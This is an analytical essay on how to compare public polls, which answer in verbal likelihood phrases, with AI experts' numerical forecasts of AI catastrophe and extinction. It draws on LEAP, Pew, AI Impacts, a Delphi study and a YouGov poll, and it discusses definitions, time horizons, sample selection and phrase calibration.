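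The job question tests whether people use the same cut-points for ordinary and terrible events. Manski describes two US surveys that asked about the risk of losing a job. The General Social Survey offered four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely", and the Survey of Economic Expectations asked for a percent chance. People seem willing to answer in percentages. Manski reports that they answer such questions at least as often as traditional verbal ones, although most round to a multiple of 5 or 10.

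Before the first question, interviewers for the Survey of Economic Expectations also told people that 2% or 5% may be "almost no chance" and that 20% or so may mean "not much chance". This helps respondents use the scale, but a calibration study should avoid it because it teaches them the link between words and numbers that the study is trying to measure. A practice question about tomorrow's rain, which the survey also used, would do less harm.

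The analyst should test the conversion on people who weren't used to build it, as Ho and colleagues did with their tables. For example, the analyst could build *G*ₖ from the group that answered in words and then gave a percentage, and use it to predict the average percentage in the group that answered in the opposite order. If the prediction is 20% and the actual average is 35%, the conversion isn't ready to use on a poll. A large gap between the percentage and 1-in-X groups would be a different problem, because each verbal answer would then have two numerical translations, with no obvious way to choose between them.

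Many people's verbal and numerical answers will probably conflict. Łyziak describes a Dutch survey in which about a third of the people who said prices would rise faster gave a number that implied the opposite. In a Polish survey, 37% of those who said "faster" and 47% of those who said "slower" gave inconsistent numbers. On average, though, Polish respondents who chose a higher verbal answer also gave higher numbers. Dropping everyone who contradicts themselves would make the words look more precise than they are and leave out people whose answers the original poll counted. It would be better to publish the results both with and without them.

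The second interview would help show whether people have a stable belief to convert. *Do People Have Economic Expectations?* (Andre, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) questions how far people hold expectations about the economy before a researcher asks. It notes that people are often inattentive and give fragile answers that depend on context. Most people have more experience of prices than of existential risk, so their estimates for AI are probably at least as fragile. If someone says 2% one week and 40% two weeks later, but chooses "somewhat likely" both times, the verbal answer may be more stable than the number, and it may not correspond to any single probability.

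## What do the public and experts say when asked the same question?

When a survey asks the public and experts the same question and both answer in percentages, nobody has to guess what "somewhat likely" means. Few surveys have done this for serious harm from AI. In one from mid-2026, the median member of the public gave a major AI-driven disaster by 2050 a 35% chance, and the median expert gave it 62%. This is the reverse of what poll headlines might lead readers to expect, but a disaster could qualify with as few as 50 deaths, and the public panel was quite unlike an ordinary poll sample.

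### Who is on the panel?

The survey was the ninth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains how the institute recruited its three groups.

The experts come from four fields. The computer scientists are mostly highly cited AI researchers and people who wrote top-rated conference papers. The economists include people who study AI and new technology. The industry group worked on leading AI models or at well-funded AI companies. The policy group are research staff at institutions prominent in debates about AI. The institute also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others.

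The lists for the four fields had about 4,000 names. By the first report, 280 people had completed at least one survey, including 11% of the policy list and 3% of the industry list. The institute weights the experts' answers so that the group resembles the original lists on observable characteristics, and this leaves the main results unchanged. Weighting can't correct for differences the lists don't record. For example, people who worry about AI may be more willing to join a panel about it.

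The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc., a company that keeps a list of highly accurate forecasters. Most had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence. Many people in the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute weights the group's answers to match the US population.

Answering LEAP's questions takes much more effort than answering a poll. In the first three waves, the median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median superforecaster 90. Pew Research Center, a large US polling organization, aims for 10 to 15 minutes. LEAP also gives panelists background information and past figures for each question, and ties part of their pay to accuracy. The pay gives them little incentive to be accurate about 2100, since nobody will know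 the answer in time to pay them for it.

### A major harm event by 2050

In its ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, LEAP asked about several dangers, including cybercrime, democracies turning authoritarian and catastrophes that kill a large part of humanity. One question was how likely an AI-driven event is to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

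Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event would come by 2031, and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035, if it happened at all. Multiplying the experts' 62% by 50% suggests that a typical expert puts the chance of a major harm event by 2035 at about 31%, though multiplying medians like this is only approximate.

The public's figure may be lower because people pictured different events than forecasters did. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Someone who thinks of an AI disaster as a robot uprising may not have counted harm caused by a faulty software update.

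Another is that the public expects AI to be less capable. The eighth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, included questions about when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, and whether AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years would be positive. The table shows those answers next to the harm question.

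| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting a somewhat or very positive effect on the US | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Chance of a major harm event by 2050 (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The superforecasters expected the fastest progress, were the most positive about AI's effect and gave the highest probability of a major harm event. The public ranked lowest on all three. Three groups aren't much evidence, but the pattern makes sense, because people who expect AI to be powerful and widely used will expect more good from it and more accidents.

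If that's right, a pollster can't assume that a group with a gloomy view of AI assigns a high probability to disaster. A person can dislike AI because it makes bad art and takes jobs, and still think it's too weak to bring down a power grid.

### A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity

LEAP also asked about a global catastrophe directly caused by AI, which it defined as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. At today's population, that is more than 800 million deaths.

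Panelists answered under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The estimates made without any such assumption come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
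|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, no assumption about progress | – | 4.2% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, if progress is rapid | – | – | 15% |

The institute says the chance is roughly five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. That is correct for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the chance is more than twelve times as high, starting from a much lower base.

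In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

Much therefore depends on how fast AI improves, and panelists may have expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, while AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. LEAP's eighth wave suggests the same. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. One model had already reached 3.1 hours before the wave closed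 in May. An expert who keeps both conditional estimates but comes to think rapid progress is more likely should move from 5% toward 10%.

The size of the event affects experts' estimates even more than the speed of progress does. For 2050, the median expert gave a 62% chance to an event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a 2% chance to one that kills a tenth of humanity. If a poll asks about an AI "catastrophe" without defining it, respondents could have either event in mind.

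The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for the larger catastrophe, so we can't tell from it whether the public's estimate would again be lower. The order of the groups on the smaller event is a poor guide to their order on the larger one. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe of this size about a 2% chance by 2100, against 12% for the AI experts. Four years later, LEAP's superforecasters gave the smaller event a higher chance than its experts did. The panels were different, but a group can consistently give the smaller event a higher chance than another group does while giving the larger one a lower chance.

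The summary has no separate estimate for extinction. But extinction caused by AI would also count as a catastrophe of this size unless it happened very slowly, so the median expert's estimate for it by 2100 should be 5% or less.

### Pew's comparison of the public and AI experts

Pew asked the public and AI experts the same questions in words. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October that year. The adults belong to a standing panel that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random, so nearly every US adult has a chance of selection. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences who lived in the US. Pew did not weight their answers because there are no reliable figures on the makeup of the whole population of AI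 experts.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
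| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |

None of the results in Pew's overview concerns extinction or mass deaths. The most serious harms it covers are job loss, bias, impersonation, false information and the misuse of personal data, so we can infer little from it about how likely either group thinks a catastrophe is. Pew also asked for opinions, not forecasts. Murphy and colleagues point out that Pew's questions about the next 20 years aren't about outcomes anyone could later measure.

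The study is still useful here because it shows how to deal with the possibility that experts and the public use words differently, even when they answer the same question. A researcher might reserve "extremely concerned" for things that keep them awake at night, while the average poll respondent uses it for anything bad. The experts' answers would then look calmer than the public's even if both groups were equally concerned.

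The experts were 31 points less likely than the public to be highly concerned about job loss, but 4 points more likely to be highly concerned about inaccurate information. A general habit of using milder words would push all of the experts' answers in the same direction, so it can't explain both results, and at least some of the disagreement about jobs must be real.

Some of Pew's other answers hardly depend on vague words. "Fewer jobs", for example, means much the same to everyone. When the survey asked about particular occupations, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, even though the experts were less worried about jobs overall.

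An extinction poll could use the same method by having both groups use one verbal scale to rate several outcomes, such as AI destroying humanity, a pandemic killing a tenth of the world's people and a large earthquake in California. If experts rated AI lower than the public did but rated the other two the same, the gap on AI would probably not come from the groups using the words differently. It still could, because people's use of a phrase can depend on how rare or terrible the event is, and that effect may differ between experts and the public.

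### The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

The expert figure that people most often compare with polls comes from a survey that did not include the public. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their answers. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

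The 5% median and the 16.2% mean summarize the same answers, so a writer can make experts sound calm or alarmed by choosing which one to cite. The mean is higher because some researchers gave high estimates. If half of the group gave 5% or less, the upper half must have averaged between about 27% and 32%. "Experts put the risk at 5%" is a poor summary because it leaves out this division.

Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so the median was below 10% with one wording and at least 10% with another.

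Many of the researchers, too, were both optimistic and worried. About 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. So about a third of all the researchers held both views. A poll that asked only whether AI's effects would be mostly good or mostly bad would not have shown their worry.

LEAP's median expert also gave 5%, but this does little to confirm the AI Impacts figure because the two questions were about different events. LEAP's catastrophe requires 800 million deaths by 2100. The AI Impacts question had no deadline and included futures where humanity permanently loses control but nobody dies.

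The survey is now three years old, and AI has changed a lot since then. There is a 2024 edition, but AI Impacts doesn't seem to have published its results. In July 2025, lead author Katja Grace said they "should be out soon", in reply to a forum post by AlexChalk (2025) asking for more recent surveys, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a more recent survey in which over half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This is a view about policy, so it can't be used as a probability estimate. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might think that is far too high to continue development, while another who puts it at 20% might think a pause would only hand the lead to someone worse.

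### Are LEAP's public panelists like ordinary poll respondents?

LEAP's question about AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years was close to Pew's. Experts in the two surveys gave nearly the same answer, but the public groups' answers were 25 points apart.

| Expect a positive effect on the US | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, August–October 2024 | 56% | 17% |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | 57.5% | 42.0% |

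Other polls give little sign that Americans warmed to AI between the two surveys. In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals from 2023 to 2026 and barely changed among conservatives. Small differences in the questions could matter, but only if they affected the public's answers and not the experts'. The most likely explanation is that people who join a forecasting panel and stay on it are more interested in AI, or more comfortable with it, than the average American. LEAP weights the group to resemble the country in characteristics such as age and education, but that doesn't correct the problem if, among people of the same age and education, those keener on AI are more likely to join.

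Being on the panel might also change people. They practice every month, read background material and can compare their forecasts with other people's. But nine months after its first wave, LEAP repeated a question about how important AI would be by 2040 compared with earlier technologies. The public's average answer moved by only 0.07 points on a 10-point scale, against 0.39 for the superforecasters. So most of the difference between LEAP's public and Pew's was probably there from the start.

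Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why the public expects less from AI, either. Murphy and colleagues compared public panelists who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group consistently expected more progress than the other.

It is hard to tell whether an ordinary poll sample would have answered above or below 35%. Pew's public respondents were gloomier than LEAP's, which suggests a higher number. But the gloomier groups within LEAP gave lower probabilities of a major harm event, so the number could also be lower.

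Asking for percentages also doesn't remove the effects of answer format. These effects can be enormous for very small probabilities, as they were when the college graduates answered in percentages and in odds, but they are probably smaller for an event that people put at 35% or 62%.

Two additions would make LEAP much more useful for interpreting polls. The institute could put its harm and catastrophe questions to a fresh random sample of adults and show the background material to only half of them. That would separate the effect of who joins the panel from the effect of what they read. It could also ask its existing panelists the Yahoo/YouGov question about AI destroying humanity, with the same four verbal answers, and then ask for a percentage chance of the same event. That would show what number AI researchers mean by "somewhat likely" and whether everyone else means the same.

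## How should a verbal poll be compared with an expert's number?

A poll and an expert forecast can differ in five ways before anyone has to interpret a likelihood phrase, and one of these, the definition of the event, can change a number by a factor of 70. The words should therefore come last:

1. Compare the events, including how many deaths or how much damage each question requires.
2. Compare the time horizons.
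3. Check whether either question told people to assume something, such as rapid AI progress.
4. Check who answered, and when.
5. Check whether each result is a share, a median or a mean.
6. Only then ask what numbers the likelihood phrases stand for.

If the questions are about quite different events, it's better to stop at the first step, because knowing exactly what "somewhat likely" means wouldn't make the answers comparable.

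### The event and the time horizon

In late 2025, 272 AI experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' reasons. The experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). LEAP's median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.3% chance. The Delphi figure is about 70 times as high, though the periods are almost the same.

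Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of "catastrophe". In LEAP, it means the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people. In the Delphi study, it means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilizational scale, such as the global collapse of democracy, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

LEAP's question about a smaller disaster is a closer match because it uses the same $100 billion threshold. Its median expert gave that event a 62% chance by 2050, and a 25% chance of happening by 2031 if it happened at all. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, which is not far from the Delphi figure of 21.5%. The match isn't exact because LEAP also counts events with only 50 deaths, while the Delphi figure covers just one of 24 kinds of risk and is a mean rather than a median.

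Adding up the 24 Delphi risks would be a mistake because some of them overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon fits under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues also did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen.

News reports also tend to leave out the definition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes the finding as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that "could kill millions". The experts had estimated the chance of catastrophic harm, not of AI gaining a capability, and the definition of catastrophic harm included purely financial losses.

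Questions without deadlines cause similar problems. A poll that asks about "some point in the future" is better compared with an expert survey that also has no deadline, like the one AI Impacts ran in 2023, than with a forecast for 2100.

### Conditions attached to the question

LEAP's median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance if AI progress is rapid by 2030, and 5% with no assumption about progress. The Delphi experts estimated 21.5% under business as usual, and about 12% if governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk.

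Most polls of the public attach no condition, so the comparable expert number is the unconditional one. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 64% called it likely that AI will eventually be able to perform any intellectual task a human can, but LEAP's rapid scenario has this happening by 2030.

If a survey publishes only conditional estimates, an analyst could average them, weighting each by the probability of its condition. LEAP's early 23% figure for rapid progress can't be used as a weight because it is a predicted share of panelists, not a probability. It may not measure even that share accurately, since titotal reports in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that at least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong question. LEAP's experts also estimated the risk of catastrophe without a condition, so no weighting is necessary.

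### Which experts?

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. The lowest estimate, 5%, matched the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers.

A journalist could truthfully report that "experts" put the risk at 25% or at 5%, depending on the group. People who think these risks are small rarely make a career of reducing them, so a summit of this kind leaves out most of the skeptics. The organizers also published only the answers of people who agreed to share them. But the participants have thought about the question far longer than most AI researchers, so it isn't obvious that their answer should count for less. A fair comparison needs to include which group was asked and how its members were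 chosen.

The events differ here too. The summit's question covered any cause, not just AI, and counted disempowerment as well as extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be bad.

Kestin and Soares found an even higher median among people who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard in March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys was in the 40–60% bracket. The question was adapted from one that AI Impacts had asked researchers, whose median answer was 5%.

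Kestin and Soares list several reasons why the two results aren't comparable. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title. They were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which the researchers were not. The audience picked from seven brackets, while the researchers typed a number. More than two years had also passed, during which AI improved considerably.

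Their survey includes a better test of how much the choice of people matters. They asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the same wording as two earlier surveys. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Since the wording was the same, the gaps must come mostly from who answered and when. Opinions can also shift quickly. After about an hour of talk and discussion, the audience's median had moved up to the 60–80% bracket.

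### The statistic

Comparing 53% with 10% compares a share of poll respondents with the experts' median estimate. One way to make the two comparable is to convert the poll's answers into probabilities and take their median or mean, which requires assumptions about every phrase on the scale. The other is to leave the poll in words and work out which answer the median expert would have chosen.

The second method works because the answers have an order. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, about 47% chose one of the two "unlikely" answers and 34% chose "somewhat likely". If we line up the respondents from the least to the most convinced, the person in the middle said "somewhat likely". Apart from sampling error, we know that person's answer, but we don't know what probability they had in mind.

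### From the expert's number to words

Suppose someone believes there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity and has to choose between "very likely", "somewhat likely", "not very likely" and "not likely at all". They would probably choose "not very likely", but this is less certain than it seems.

The measured phrase closest to 10% is "quite unlikely", which Lichtenstein and Newman's participants put at 11%. Official tables label a 10% chance "very unlikely" in US intelligence reports, "highly unlikely" in British ones and "unlikely" in climate reports. Kestin and Soares printed "unlikely" beside their 5–20% bracket. All of these phrases are negative, but none is on the poll's scale.

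The best available figures for the poll's own labels come from Duan and colleagues, who pooled human readings of 115 phrases. They put "somewhat likely" at 59% and "not likely" at 21%. These values are rough because some of the older studies used rating scales or ranges, which Duan and colleagues converted to a common scale. There is still no figure for "not likely at all". The nearest phrase in Kucharski's quiz is "almost no chance", with a median of 2%.

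With these values, the answer depends on how people judge closeness. 10% is 8 percentage points from 2% and 11 from 21%, so a person who compares differences would tick "not likely at all". Someone who compares ratios would tick "not very likely", because 10% is five times 2% but about half of 21%.

A respondent who considers only the order of the answers might also choose the bottom one, since four equal steps would put every probability up to 25% there.

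Most people would probably call a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies "not very likely", because "not likely at all" sounds dismissive and few people would dismiss such a risk. Fear might lead some to choose "somewhat likely", as it may have done for the students who described a 10% chance of a hurricane, but hardly anyone would choose "very likely".

The next table applies the same reasoning to other estimates. Its answers are judgments based on the measured values above, since nobody has tested them on this scale.

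| Estimate | Probable answer | How firm is this? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Not likely at all | Firm |
| 5% | Not likely at all or not very likely | Could easily be either |
| 10% | Not very likely | Fairly weak, but "very likely" is almost ruled out |
| 25% | Not very likely | Fairly weak, since some would say "somewhat likely" |
| 62% | Somewhat likely | Fairly firm |

*Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) argues that the range for each phrase should be wider when turning phrases into numbers than when turning numbers into phrases, because people allow for others using words differently. In *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019), readings of most phrases covered 30 to 40 percentage points, so an expert's number can fall within the range of several phrases.

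Another advantage of converting the expert's number into words is that the analyst doesn't need to know how common each belief is. Converting the poll's answers into numbers would require this information, which is what the analyst wants to find out.

### The 53% and the 10%

The full comparison starts with the differences that have nothing to do with likelihood phrases.

| | Yahoo/YouGov's 53% | LEAP's 10% | What matching them would do |
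|---|---|---|---|
| Event | AI will destroy humanity | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | Probably lower the expert number, since destruction is more extreme |
| Time horizon | "At some point in the future" | By 2100 | Raise the expert number, or lower the poll's |
| Condition | None | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Lower the expert number to 5% |
| Population | US adults, October 2025 | AI experts, May–June 2026 | Nothing, as this is the difference of interest, but the dates should match |
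| Statistic | Share who chose either "likely" answer | Median estimate | Replace the 53% with the middle respondent's answer |

Three of these can be at least partly corrected. Dropping the condition leaves 5%. The middle respondent's answer, "somewhat likely", can replace the share. The event can stay as it is if the reader remembers that the experts' figure for outright destruction would probably be lower still. The exception is a respondent who pictures "destroying humanity" as the end of civilization with most people surviving, because that might not count as a catastrophe in LEAP.

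A difference in time horizon between the poll and the expert's number can't be corrected. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that AI destroys humanity in the next thousand years may put the chance by 2100 at 5%, the same as LEAP's median expert.

Setting aside the time horizon, the middle respondent said "somewhat likely", and the median expert would probably have said "not very likely" or "not likely at all". In the poll's sample, the public's middle answer is therefore at least one step higher. But the margin of error is 3.1 points, so a share of 53% can't be distinguished from half. If 4% of respondents had answered one step lower, the two middle answers might have been the same.

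To express the poll as a number, we have to assign a probability to each phrase. The table shows three sets of values. The first is about as low as seems believable, the second uses the measured values for the same or similar phrases, and the third is high.

| Reading | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Not very likely | Not likely at all | Public's mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 10% | 2% | 0% | 14% |
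| Measured | 85% | 59% | 21% | 2% | 44% |
| High | 95% | 75% | 30% | 5% | 55% |

All three estimates of the chance that AI *ever* destroys humanity are above 10%, and they would fall below that only if respondents used words strangely. If the 20% who said "very likely" meant 50% or more on average, the mean would be at least 10% even if everyone else meant 0%. In Kucharski's quiz, nine in ten people read "highly likely" as 75% or more.

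A mean shouldn't be compared with LEAP's median, though. The AI Impacts survey is a better match because its question had no deadline and its mean is known. The researchers' mean for extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 16.2%, which is slightly above the public's mean on the low reading and far below it on the other two. So even the claim that the public's average estimate is higher than the researchers' depends a little on how the words are read. The claim is very probably true if the public's answers were sincere, but respondents' contradictory answers to other predictions in the same list give some reason to doubt that.

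The median is even harder to pin down. The middle respondent is among the least convinced of those who said "somewhat likely". If everyone switched from "not likely" to "somewhat likely" at the same probability, the public's median would be just above that cut-point. The cut-point would be 40% if it were halfway between the measured values for the two answers, but it could be 10% or less on the low reading.

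Two conclusions survive every plausible reading of the words:

- At least a fifth of US adults, if they answered sincerely, think the chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity is well above 10%, because nobody uses "very likely" for a chance that small.
- The public is deeply divided. The 14% who said "not likely at all" and the 20% who said "very likely" can't have similar numbers in mind.

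The share of people who give an AI catastrophe at least a 10% chance doesn't set the public apart from experts. The median LEAP expert gave a catastrophe a 10% chance under rapid progress, so at least half gave 10% or more. Between 38% and 51% of the AI Impacts researchers gave at least 10% to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. The matching share of the public could be as low as 20%, if only those who said "very likely" meant at least 10%, or as high as 86%, if everyone did except those who said "not likely at all".

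The poll can't establish any of three popular conclusions: that most Americans think AI will probably destroy humanity, that the typical American thinks this is more likely by 2100 than the typical expert does, and that the two groups are 43 points apart.

### Does LEAP's own public sample contradict the poll?

LEAP's public panelists put the chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2050 at a median of 35%, far below the experts' 62%. The public could think a smaller disaster is less likely than experts do and still worry more about the end of humanity, which may seem odd.

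The public can consistently give the smaller disaster a lower probability than experts do and the larger one a higher probability. LEAP's median expert gave the smaller disaster a 62% chance by 2050 and the death of a tenth of humanity a 2% chance, a ratio of about 31 to 1. If the public gives the smaller disaster a 35% chance, its estimate for the larger one exceeds 2% whenever its own ratio is below about 17 to 1. Someone could easily hold both views if they think AI will probably stay too weak to do much damage, but would be very hard to stop if it didn't.

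LEAP's figure puts a ceiling on the public's estimate. If AI destroyed humanity by 2050, that would also count as the smaller disaster LEAP asked about, so a panelist who gave the smaller disaster 35% can't consistently give destruction by 2050 more than 35%. Half of the panel gave 35% or less, and 53% of the poll's respondents called destruction likely. If the two groups had the same views, at least 3% of people would give the smaller disaster 35% or less and also call destruction likely. They would have to be thinking of a date after 2050, or using "somewhat likely" for a chance of 35% or less.

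The overlap is small, so the results don't conflict even if we assume, unrealistically, that the two groups think alike. LEAP's public panelists are much more positive about AI than ordinary poll respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary also has no public estimate for the larger catastrophe, which would directly test whether the results conflict.

For the one serious disaster where both experts and the public gave percentages in the same LEAP wave, the public's number was lower. This is a good reason to name the event when writing that "the public is more worried about AI than experts are."

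### Is it better not to convert the words at all?

There are strong reasons to publish the answers as they are. The finding that 34% said "somewhat likely" requires no assumptions about what the phrase means, and another pollster can repeat the question and compare the results. People who repeat a converted number tend to leave out its assumptions, much as Axios' summary left out the Delphi study's financial threshold. Some respondents may also have had no number in mind, and converting their answers would attribute one to them. A range of 14% to 55% is so wide that many readers will ignore it and remember the middle.

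Readers convert the words anyway, and usually badly. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) is about the Yahoo/YouGov poll, and its headline turns "somewhat likely" into a firm prediction. Only the 20% who said "very likely" come close to thinking that AI *will* destroy humanity. A stated range would have shown that "somewhat likely" might mean 10% or 75%. People who have to weigh the public's view against a forecast also need a number, and if nobody gives them a range, they may use the 53%.

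A news report should quote the verbal answers rather than convert them to numbers, because it rarely has room to explain the assumptions. Giving the two "likely" answers separately prevents the worst misreading. An analysis that compares the poll with expert forecasts should give a range and state the value it assumes for each phrase, the period it covers, and whether the range is for the mean or the median. It shouldn't give a single best estimate unless the analyst has a calibration sample.

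A news report that mentions both surveys could say:

In an October 2025 YouGov poll, 20% of US adults said it was "very likely" and 34% "somewhat likely" that AI will destroy humanity at some point in the future. A separate 2026 survey was about a less extreme event, and the median AI expert in it gave a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.
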